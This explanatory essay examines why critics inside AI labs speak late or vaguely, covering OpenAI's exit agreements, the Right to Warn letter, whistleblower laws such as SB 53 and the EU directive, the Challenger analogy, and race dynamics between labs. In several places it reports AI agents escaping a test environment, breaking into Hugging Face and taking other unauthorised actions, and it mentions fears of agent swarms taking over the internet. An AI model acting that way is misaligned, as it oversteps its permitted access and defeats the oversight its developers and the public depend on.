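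Even vested shares can be hard to sell. While a lab is private, its employees cannot sell on a stock exchange and have to wait for the company to arrange a sale to investors. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had let current employees sell up to $10 million of shares in some of these sales, but former employees only $2 million. Later that month, OpenAI said it would treat both groups alike. A company that controls these sales can keep a critic from selling their shares without having to cancel them.

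Employees also sign a confidentiality agreement, normally when they join, that forbids them to reveal non-public information. Non-disparagement clauses usually come in the exit paperwork. A former tester bound only by confidentiality may say that the company rushes its launches, but cannot publish the test report that would prove it. A tester who has also signed a non-disparagement clause cannot make the criticism either.

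Confidentiality may be one reason so many resignation letters, including Sharma's, stay general. But a critic with no good example would write the same kind of letter, so readers cannot tell whether a vague critic is withholding evidence or has none.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement that few outsiders knew about until Vox (2024) described it on 17 May. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the Vox reporter, who had seen the document. The agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI "for the rest of their lives", or even to admit that it existed. People who refused to sign could lose their vested shares, which they had already earned as pay.

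Kokotajlo refused. He found his shares hard to value, but thought they made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal left him free to criticise the company but not to reveal its secrets, because he was still bound by the duty of confidentiality he had accepted when he joined.

The ban on mentioning the agreement also hid its effects. William Saunders, who had worked on the superalignment team, left in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when someone asked why. In June he signed the *Right to Warn* letter under his own name. He may have had other reasons for his earlier silence, but when people cannot disclose that they signed such an agreement, nobody can tell them apart from people who have no complaint.

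OpenAI changed its account several times within a week. It first told Vox that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company thought this was a new policy. When asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

On 18 May, Altman conceded on X that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He said the company had never used it and he had not known about it, and he called the episode one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running openai". Documents that surfaced a few days later carried his signature and gave the company broad power over employees' shares. His signature casts doubt on his claim that he did not know, although chief executives sign many documents without reading them closely.

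OpenAI backed down on 23 May, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. It told former employees in writing that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their promise not to criticise it. The main exception was agreements in which the company had made the same promise in return.

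Altman's point that OpenAI never took anyone's shares is weaker than it sounds, because a threat can silence a whole group of former employees without being carried out. If 99 out of 100 sign and keep quiet, the company has only one person to punish and can choose not to.

### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

The *Right to Warn* letter appeared on 4 June, less than two weeks after the reversal. It called on AI companies to accept four principles:

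1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by holding back vested pay.
2. They would set up an anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would let those employees raise concerns in public too, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

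By then, OpenAI had largely conceded the part of the first principle that concerned its own exit terms. The fourth principle went much further, because it would sometimes excuse a deliberate leak. The signatories accepted that employees should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one existed, but they did not say who would judge whether a process was adequate or had failed. If the board considered and rejected an employee's warning, the employee might sincerely think the process had failed, while the board thought it had worked as intended.

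In July, *The Washington Post* reported that unnamed whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They said the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to the authorities, and to waive the rewards the SEC pays for successful tips. They asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected people who made legally protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

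The complaint had a stronger legal basis than the objections to the lifelong ban. American companies can often pay a departing employee not to criticise them. But an SEC rule forbids companies, whether private or listed, to obstruct anyone who wants to report a possible breach of securities law, including through a confidentiality agreement.

### Why employers want confidentiality

A lab spends enormous sums on methods that a rival could copy from a few pages of notes. Some of its secrets are also dangerous to reveal. A report on how users got past a model's safeguards would help others do the same, and foreign intelligence services want the models themselves.

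Internal debate needs some privacy. A researcher who expects her memo to leak to the press will write it more cautiously or make a phone call instead. After a leak, managers often show sensitive results to fewer people, which can leave the safety team knowing less about the company's models than before.

Critics of the labs accept much of this. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders separated trade secrets, which would let another organisation reproduce a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. On this view, a former employee should be able to reveal that a lab skipped a test without revealing how the model works. The distinction is useful, but it does not cover the report on broken safeguards, which might be very valuable to a criminal even if it is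 worthless to a competitor.

These arguments justify keeping information from the press and from rivals, but they are much weaker reasons to keep it from a regulator that can hold it in confidence. They also do not justify a non-disparagement clause, which can bar criticism that reveals no secret, such as "the company hurries its launches". An employer could say that it offers severance pay in exchange for ending a dispute, and that nobody has to take the money. That defence did not fit OpenAI's old terms, because the money at risk already belonged to the departing employees.

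### What an employee gives up by speaking

Suppose that a lab gives an engineer shares worth $2 million, which vest evenly over four years. After two years she owns $1 million of them and is waiting for the rest. She has come to believe that the lab releases models before it has tested them properly. To keep the sums simple, assume that the share price never changes and that her next employer would match her salary but not her shares. Assume also that if she complains to her managers, there is a 20% chance that they soon dismiss her. (Nobody has measured this chance at a real lab.)

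| What she does | Shares she keeps if the lab cancels the vested shares of anyone who criticises it | Shares she keeps if vested shares are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Stays two more years and says nothing | $2 million | $2 million |
| Complains to her managers, and stays if they let her | $1.8 million on average | $1.8 million on average |
| Leaves now and criticises the lab in public | None | $1 million |
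| Stays silent for two more years, then leaves and criticises the lab | None | $2 million |

Suppose an employee has $1 million in vested shares and another $1 million that will vest within two years. If the lab can cancel vested shares, public criticism costs her $2 million whenever she makes it. If it can't, criticism costs her $1 million now and nothing in two years. A reform like OpenAI's therefore makes speaking cheaper, but it also rewards people for speaking late, when the models that worried them have been in use for years. If the lab grants new shares every year, she will always have a reason to wait. Coxon chose not to wait and left two months before his shares vested.

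Complaining to managers costs the employee $200,000 on average, less than any other way of speaking up immediately. This may be one reason why all six whistleblowers in AIWI's compilation had tried internal channels first. But that average combines a four-in-five chance that she loses nothing with a one-in-five chance that she is dismissed and loses $1 million. If she is dismissed, it will be easy to attribute her later criticism to resentment.

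The sums also affect which worried employees the public hears from. An engineer who thinks her lab is somewhat careless will seldom give up $1 million to say so, while one who thinks AI may kill everyone within ten years has less reason to care about her shares. People who are already rich can also afford to speak, which is roughly what the commenter who mocked Robinson had noticed. If this reasoning is right, which no study has tested, public critics will be gloomier than their worried colleagues because the potential loss keeps moderates quiet. The label "doomer" would then seem to fit the critics quite well, even if milder concern were common inside the lab.

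### What the labs promise, and what a stock-market listing changes

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Anthropic, too, had used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, as one of its co-founders acknowledged in July 2024. The co-founder said that anyone who had signed one was free to raise safety concerns. That October, Anthropic promised in its published safety rules that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly or from disclosing that the clause existed.

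Less is public about the other labs. The Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies in July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. The other six included Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. An unpublished policy may be good, but outsiders cannot check whether the company follows it, and job applicants cannot compare it with another lab's.

A stock-market listing gives a lab less control over shares that have vested. After an initial period, usually about six months, employees can sell them to anyone, and the company no longer decides who takes part in a sale. The lab keeps its control over unvested shares, so the engineer who left after two years would still lose $1 million. A listing might even make her colleagues more hostile, since they could see their savings lose value on the day her warning appeared.

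The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of listed companies, including long-listed ones such as Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, when they report fraud against shareholders. Frances Haugen used securities law in 2021 when she complained to the SEC that Facebook had misled investors about the harm its products did. An AI researcher could make a similar complaint if a lab had given investors false assurances about safety, but not merely because its next model was dangerous.

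Small details in such laws can exclude many people. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, report that the US Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley. In many of these cases, the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed parent company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

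### Why American law covers crime better than danger

The United States has no general whistleblower law. Congress has protected employees one industry at a time, often after a scandal, and each law covers particular kinds of wrongdoing. Federal law protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public only if they work for the government. Most states, though not New York, protect private employees only when they report a breach of the law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) sets out these gaps as part of a campaign for a new federal law.

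Tying protection to illegality has a reasonable motive: a judge can compare an employee's report with a statute, but deciding whether something was dangerous may require the judge to settle a technical dispute between experts. This approach works badly in a new industry, where risks appear before there are rules to address them. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might break out of its test environment, as happened before the intrusion at Hugging Face, and who warned a government body. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee.

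Trade-secret law has the same limit. Since 2016, a federal law has protected people who give the government a trade secret in confidence, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law.

Employees also have to prove why they lost their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues treat the case as part of a pattern of silencing, but the facts they give are also consistent with OpenAI's account.

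### California's SB 53

California tried to fill part of this gap with SB 53, whose whistleblower rules took effect in January 2026. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees of any company that trains a sufficiently large AI model can report violations of the law. SB 53 creates new violations for them to report, such as a large lab making false statements about catastrophic risk or failing to tell the state about a serious incident within 15 days.

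Only "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", may also report a danger that breaks no law. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

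The incident must also be of a listed type, in which a model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out does not count, however large. LawAI also points out that an incident an employee expects to kill 49 people seems to fall below the threshold, whereas New York's law can apply to serious harm to one person.

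Nobody yet knows how many employees the courts will treat as covered by SB 53. On a narrow reading, it would protect a researcher who tests models for catastrophic risks, but not someone who works on pretraining, as Coxon did. Either way, it would not have covered his posts, because it protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues with the power to investigate, but not to the press or the public. The full text is on FindLaw.

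Early drafts of the bill protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to San Francisco Public Press, which reports that the final amendment gave companies the lower risk of bad publicity and lost trade secrets that they wanted. A California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the late changes. Labs often use contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses, so the amendment excluded some of the people most likely to find a danger.

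SB 53 helps employees most in what each side has to prove. An employee has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. Outsiders could not tell whether this was true of the dismissals at Google and OpenAI.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director the report accuses. LawAI found that someone could be entitled to use the channel and still not be protected from retaliation, because using it requires only a "good faith" belief that a danger exists, while protection requires "reasonable cause", which is a higher standard.

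Under SB 53, the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, while a "large" developer has annual revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit is more likely to worry such a company, because an employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees. It is less clear what an employee would achieve by reporting a danger that breaks no law, since the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on such a report. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* objects that labs do not have to report the specifics of a risk until harm has occurred. Until then, an ill-defined group of employees bears the moral burden of deciding whether to warn the state.

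### Europe and the AI Act

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 mostly protects reports of breaches of EU law, but it may cover more warnings about AI risks than American law does. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so someone who reports that a lab is ignoring such a risk may be reporting a breach. The directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

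The directive protects contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. It also covers relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. SB 53 does not cover relatives, and LawAI thinks this omission matters in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the danger to the public is imminent. This protection is close to the fourth principle in the *Right to Warn* letter.

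Few employees of the largest labs can rely on it, because most of them work in California or London. Since 1998, British law has protected workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not it involves a crime. American campaigners are still asking Congress to adopt this rule, which has applied to Google DeepMind, based in London, for the company's whole existence.

### The federal bills

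Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. His office's announcement, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, gives the labs' restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as a reason for the bill. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who tell Congress, a regulator, the Justice Department or a manager about a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Employees could not sign these rights away, and a company that retaliated might have to reinstate the employee and pay double the lost wages.

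| Law | Protects contractors | Covers dangers that break no law | Protects statements to the press | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes, at listed companies | No | No | In force |
| SB 53 | No | Only catastrophic ones, and only for covered employees | No | In force since January 2026 |
| EU directive with the AI Act | Yes | Mostly no, but the AI Act makes it illegal to neglect some dangers | In some cases | Has covered the AI Act since August 2026 |
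| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | Yes | No | Proposed |

The Senate sent Grassley's bill to a committee on the day he introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no further action by June 2026. In June, he and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from the same month, also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) describes a narrower bill, introduced in October, to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer-protection agency. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends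 in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Even groups that want strict AI laws have not made whistleblowers their first priority. In September, a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) set out minimum terms for a federal AI law and listed whistleblower protections among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". California's rules, at least, look safer than they did. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three leading federal bills on frontier AI would override stronger state laws.

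Gitau and colleagues support Grassley's bill but identify several weaknesses. The bill protects a report of danger only where the company has failed to "appropriately respond", so a lab could cite almost any response as a defense. It does not protect an employee's visa, which matters in an industry that hires worldwide. It also doesn't mention shares. Suppose the engineer in the example earns $300,000 a year, loses her job for a protected report and wins her case after a year without work. Double back pay would give her $600,000, but she might not recover the $1 million of shares that had not yet vested, because American courts have not settled how to treat them.

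Outside evaluators may get no protection from the bill. A researcher at an organisation that tests a lab's models is not the lab's employee, and often not its contractor either. A researcher who saw that a lab had reported only its favourable results could therefore have no claim if the lab retaliated. The number of outside evaluators will soon grow, since Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

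## Deadlines, weak safety teams and competition as causes of dissent

Contracts and gaps in the law help to explain why critics of AI labs speak late and leave out details, but not why they had something to complain about. In its strongest form, the structural explanation is that the labs cause the complaints. They hire people to look for danger but give them little control over what happens when they find it. They set launch dates that leave too little time to look. They are also racing one another, so a manager who agrees with a worried researcher may still feel unable to delay a launch.

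The structural explanation doesn't depend on bad motives or unusual critics. If it is right, a lab could replace everyone from its testers to its chief executive with equally capable people and still hear much the same complaints within a year or two.

### Responsible for risk, without control of the launch

*Owning Ethics* (2019), by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, studies the people technology companies put in charge of ethics, whom it calls "ethics owners". Ethics owners have to answer outside critics by changing how their colleagues work, but the colleagues' assumptions make this harder. Colleagues tend to think that clever engineers can settle ethical questions for themselves, that technology can fix the problems it causes, and that a company can afford only what the market rewards. It is much easier to offer such colleagues a checklist or a new tool than to tell them not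 to build something.

Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and Riitta Katila interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development, for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). The workers described a gap between their companies' stated policies and actual practices. They struggled to get attention in organisations built around product launches, and to measure their results where managers reward whatever they can measure. For example, if a safeguard cuts a rare harm from one conversation in 10,000 to one in 100,000 but delays the product by two weeks, people will notice the delay far more easily than the harm prevented.

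The other obstacle was frequent reorganisation, which broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on to get things done. OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety staff. It dissolved its superalignment team when Leike left in May 2024, and in February 2026 it disbanded the Mission Alignment team, which Gizmodo describes as the apparent successor. Miles Brundage, who led work on readiness for AGI, left in October 2024, and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health, left about a year later. Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment before becoming the company's chief futurist, left in July 2026, according to 爱范儿.

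Ali and her co-authors concluded that workers who raise ethical problems take on great personal risk. This helps show where the individual explanation comes from. If a company has no reliable procedure for dealing with a concern, someone has to keep raising it in meetings and persuading colleagues to act. Those colleagues then see one person who will not let the matter drop, and they may reasonably find this person tiresome without noticing that the procedure is missing.

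People who worry about AI may be drawn to safety and ethics jobs, so evidence from other staff is useful too. For *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder, Derrick Zhen, Laura Dabbish and James Herbsleb surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21. Participants' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their whole industry should exist. They could identify problems but often lacked the power to fix them, even though software engineers are well paid and in demand. Some held back because their position was precarious, for example because they needed the job to keep a visa.

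These studies describe the position of ethics staff well, but they give little evidence of how common the frustration is, because people with an ethical complaint are more likely to volunteer for an interview about ethics. The researchers heard from the workers but not from the managers who had overruled them. Most of the interviewees worked on issues like privacy and bias at ordinary technology companies, and a frontier lab may treat its safety team better.

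Frontier labs give someone the authority to stop a launch. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety specialists makes recommendations and senior executives decide, and since September 2024 a board committee has also been able to delay a release. Testers who find a problem therefore have to convince people above them. This arrangement is defensible, because a tester who would be blamed for an accident but get no credit for a useful product has a reason to say no to nearly every release. If every tester had a veto, the company might never release anything.

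### How NASA came to accept a warning sign

The best-known study of schedule pressure is Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The American space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals, known as O-rings. Vaughan, a sociologist, began by expecting to find that managers at NASA, the American space agency, had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. She found that they had mostly followed the rules. Over about five years, they and their engineers had come to treat damage that the design did not allow as acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and described it as a sequence that repeated itself:

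1. Engineers see a sign of danger. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring.
2. They officially record that the risk is greater than they had thought.
3. They study the problem. Their tests suggested that a ring would still seal with considerably more erosion, and there was a second ring behind it.
4. They officially accept the risk and give their reasons.
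5. The shuttle flies and returns safely, which seems to confirm that the reasons were good.

When engineers next found an eroded ring, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design, so somewhat worse damage seemed like a small step. After an unusually cold launch in January 1985, they found the worst damage so far, and some began to suspect that cold stiffened the rings.

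On the evening before Challenger's last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch in the cold. NASA's managers questioned the engineers' data, which were thin. Thiokol's managers then talked among themselves. One told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its advice.

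Vaughan did not think anyone had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Deadlines and tight budgets had become so ordinary that people allowed for them without being ordered to. Information also lost force as it went up the hierarchy, because each level received a shorter summary than the last.

Her account also explains why an objector in such an organisation seems unreasonable. By the tenth flight, an engineer who calls the erosion unacceptable is asking colleagues to reverse a series of official decisions that sensible people based on evidence. They can sincerely wonder why the engineer has suddenly become so difficult, although the engineer may be the only one still using the original standard.

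### Leike and Robinson on OpenAI

Leike resigned after a long dispute with OpenAI's leaders over the company's priorities, which he wrote had reached "a breaking point" (*Fortune*, 2024). He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. Outsiders could in principle check this against OpenAI's public promise in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the team's problem over four years. *Fortune* reported later in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to that share.

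Altman replied on X the same day that he was sad to see Leike go and that "he's right we have a lot more to do". The next day, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a longer reply. They said that nobody had a proven plan for the path to AGI, and that it was fine if meeting their safety standards delayed releases.

The reply was courteous, and neither man attacked Leike's character. But Leike had complained that the company put products ahead of safety, and Altman agreed only that much safety work remained. The company could do more of that work without changing its priorities.

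Robinson's complaint in October 2026 was closer to Vaughan's theory. According to 爱范儿, he had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for which safeguards a model's dangerous abilities require. In *The Atlantic* he wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, finding problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he thought this method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted labs to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with backups and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

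David Robinson gave a structural explanation for his resignation from OpenAI. *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) reports that he told NPR the "culture is broken". He did not blame his colleagues, and *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that they "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". He conceded that perhaps he should have stayed and fought for bigger changes, but said that everyone was too busy sprinting to consider them. He also wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aeroplanes or reactors safe.

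An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He added that the company was tightening security where it tests models, working more with outside evaluators and monitoring its models more closely. Constantin reports that OpenAI did hold back a model that same week, cancelling the launch of a new version of Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests.

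### How far the Challenger comparison goes

| | NASA and Thiokol | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The standard | A design that allowed no erosion of the rings | A safety framework that the company writes and can revise |
| Warning signs | Damaged rings on several flights | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and the company went on to find more unauthorised activity |
| Accepting a known risk | Officials signed off each flight | The company released GPT-6 Astra while acknowledging that it was "less monitorable" |
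| What outsiders can examine | Public inquiries, interviews and more than 100,000 pages of documents | Essays, posts, company statements and METR's report on one incident |

The comparison with NASA works best for trial and error. Every safe return seemed to justify NASA's decision to fly, and a lab that releases a model without disaster can feel justified in the same way. But a safe outcome is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. If each launch has a 5% chance of going badly wrong, ten launches in a row will still go well about 60% of the time.

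It is much less certain that anybody at OpenAI has come to see a danger as normal. Vaughan could show how judgement changed over several years among the people she studied because she had their memos and meeting records. Releasing a model that is harder to monitor might be a step in the sequence she described, or a defensible decision by people who still thought the difficulty of monitoring was a serious problem. Internal reviews of successive models would help settle this, especially if they showed what the reviewers compared each model with.

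OpenAI's recent behaviour can support either reading. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training to investigate their agents' unauthorised actions, but on 28 August OpenAI started training a model considerably more powerful than Astra (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). A cancelled launch is good evidence that safety sometimes takes priority, but it doesn't rule out normalisation, since NASA had postponed Challenger's last flight several times, mostly because of the weather.

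Vaughan's case also suggests that Robinson's remedy is harder than it sounds. NASA had layers of review, experienced safety engineers and a backup for the part that failed. Engineers cited the backup as one reason for tolerating damage to the first ring.

The strongest defence of trial and error is that some problems appear only when large numbers of people use a system. A lab that releases weaker models early can discover these problems while they are still small. Robinson could accept this defence for the chatbots of 2023 and still be right to reject it for the models of 2026, because it holds only if each failure is recoverable.

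### Agreeing with the critic and carrying on

Several insiders trace the deadlines to competition. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote after Coxon's resignation that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" rivals. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", though Nolan reports that he was speaking for himself. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI in February 2026 over its plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. She thought the company was creating "strong incentives to override its own rules", according to Tech Brew (2026). Her worry was about revenue and users' private conversations, so it supports the claim about commercial pressure but not claims about catastrophe.

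Competition has also affected the labs' written rules. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might loosen its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the decision publicly. The Next Web reports that in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a safety commitment that had applied regardless of what its competitors did.

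Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, largely accepted Coxon's account. On 13 September, five days after the resignation, he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. The day before, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had called on the industry to slow down. He wrote that AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build its successors, including at Anthropic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, noted that Coxon gave a similar time frame on television that weekend.

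Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier lab, that labs in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal.

Amodei can accept most of what Coxon said and keep building because of an argument Anthropic has made since its founding. According to this argument, AI is dangerous, but others will build it whatever Anthropic does. The world is safer if a careful company is among the leaders, because it can show the others how to behave and push for good rules, so Anthropic must stay near the front.

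Warnings about the danger can't defeat this argument, because the more dangerous AI is, the more it matters who builds it first. A critic has to deny either that rivals would go just as fast without Anthropic or that Anthropic is much more careful than they are. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) partly conceded the first objection. He thinks a leading company has more influence on the others. But he acknowledged that "being ahead also accelerates the field", so each lab adds to the pressure that the others complain about.

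### Is the race an excuse?

Amodei replied candidly about the danger, confirming the critic's main claims without discussing the critic's youth, friends or short time at the company. In an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he went further and said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. Agreeing with a critic can also benefit a chief executive, because journalists then have no argument to report and the company looks honest without having to change much. On the day of the CNN interview, paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement had required no sacrifice and had not changed anything.

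That is now too harsh. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that 14 days is far less than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require.

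The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait for each generation of models is hopelessly little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. Häggström supposes that six more generations might take AI to a critical level, in which case the waits would add 84 days in total.

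The constraint Amodei describes depends on what kind of race the labs are in. Suppose two labs could each spend three more months testing. If each lab's first choice is to release early while the other waits, both will hurry, and a promise to wait will do little because each gains by breaking it. If each would prefer that both wait, and hurries only because it doesn't trust the other, a promise that outsiders can check may be enough to slow them both.

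The labs' leaders now talk as if they were in a race that a verifiable promise could slow. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that within hours of Amodei's first essay, Altman wrote that he agreed and that OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators, while Musk replied that "Dario is right". Such agreement means little until somebody has to give up a launch. President Trump's rejection of the idea makes it more believable that competition constrains the labs, because Amodei thinks only the government can solve the legal problems raised by some forms of coordination between competitors.

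Still, Anthropic has some choice despite the race. It can postpone training by six weeks, so it cannot say that competition dictates its schedule, though nobody outside the company knows whether it could wait six months. Investors did not punish it for the delay, either. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although the rise may reflect other news.

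Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he has not said what evidence would convince him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic is not clearly on track to align a superintelligent system makes the question of evidence more pressing, because building AI safely could be possible in principle and still be beyond Anthropic on its present schedule.

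On this evidence, competition constrains Anthropic, but less than "we have no choice" implies. It would become an excuse if the company kept citing its rivals after they had accepted limits that outsiders could verify, or if it used competition to defend decisions where almost no time was at stake. The same applies to OpenAI, for which competition is a poor reason to give an outside evaluator one week of data instead of several.

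### Who is responsible if the pressure is everywhere

Structural explanations can make it hard to hold anyone responsible. The engineer blames the deadline, the manager blames the market, and each chief executive blames competitors. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result.

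AI developers seem to regard the possible harms of their work as somebody else's job. Many of the 27 developers David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023) took this view. Developers build systems from parts that other people made, for uses that other people choose.

Thompson argued for holding individuals responsible according to what they contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Officials are responsible for what they did even if someone else would have done it in their place. By this standard, a junior engineer who meets a deadline has a better excuse than the executive who set it, because the executive knew more and could have chosen another date.

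A careful structural explanation should make it easier to find the people responsible, because incentives and rules result from people's decisions. Somebody dissolved OpenAI's superalignment team, and somebody approved the exit agreements that threatened former employees' shares. Blaming these decisions on the race between labs ignores the people who made them, much as calling a critic a "doomer" ignores the critic's reasons.

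### Why most employees don't protest

Nearly everyone who works at a lab keeps quiet, even though they face the same deadlines and competitors as the critics. If the lab's structure causes dissent, the explanation should also account for their silence.

A cause can raise the rate of something without producing it in every case. If ice on a road raises crashes from one a week to ten, the ice explains the increase, even though thousands of drivers get through safely. Similarly, a lab's structure may explain why it has ten public critics instead of one, even if it doesn't explain why those ten people in particular spoke out.

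Dissent is also more widespread than the handful of resignations suggests. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed the July 2026 letter calling for ways to slow automated AI development. Signing a letter with over a thousand colleagues is much safer than resigning in public, and many more people did it, as one would expect if concern is common but the risks of speaking out keep most people from going further.

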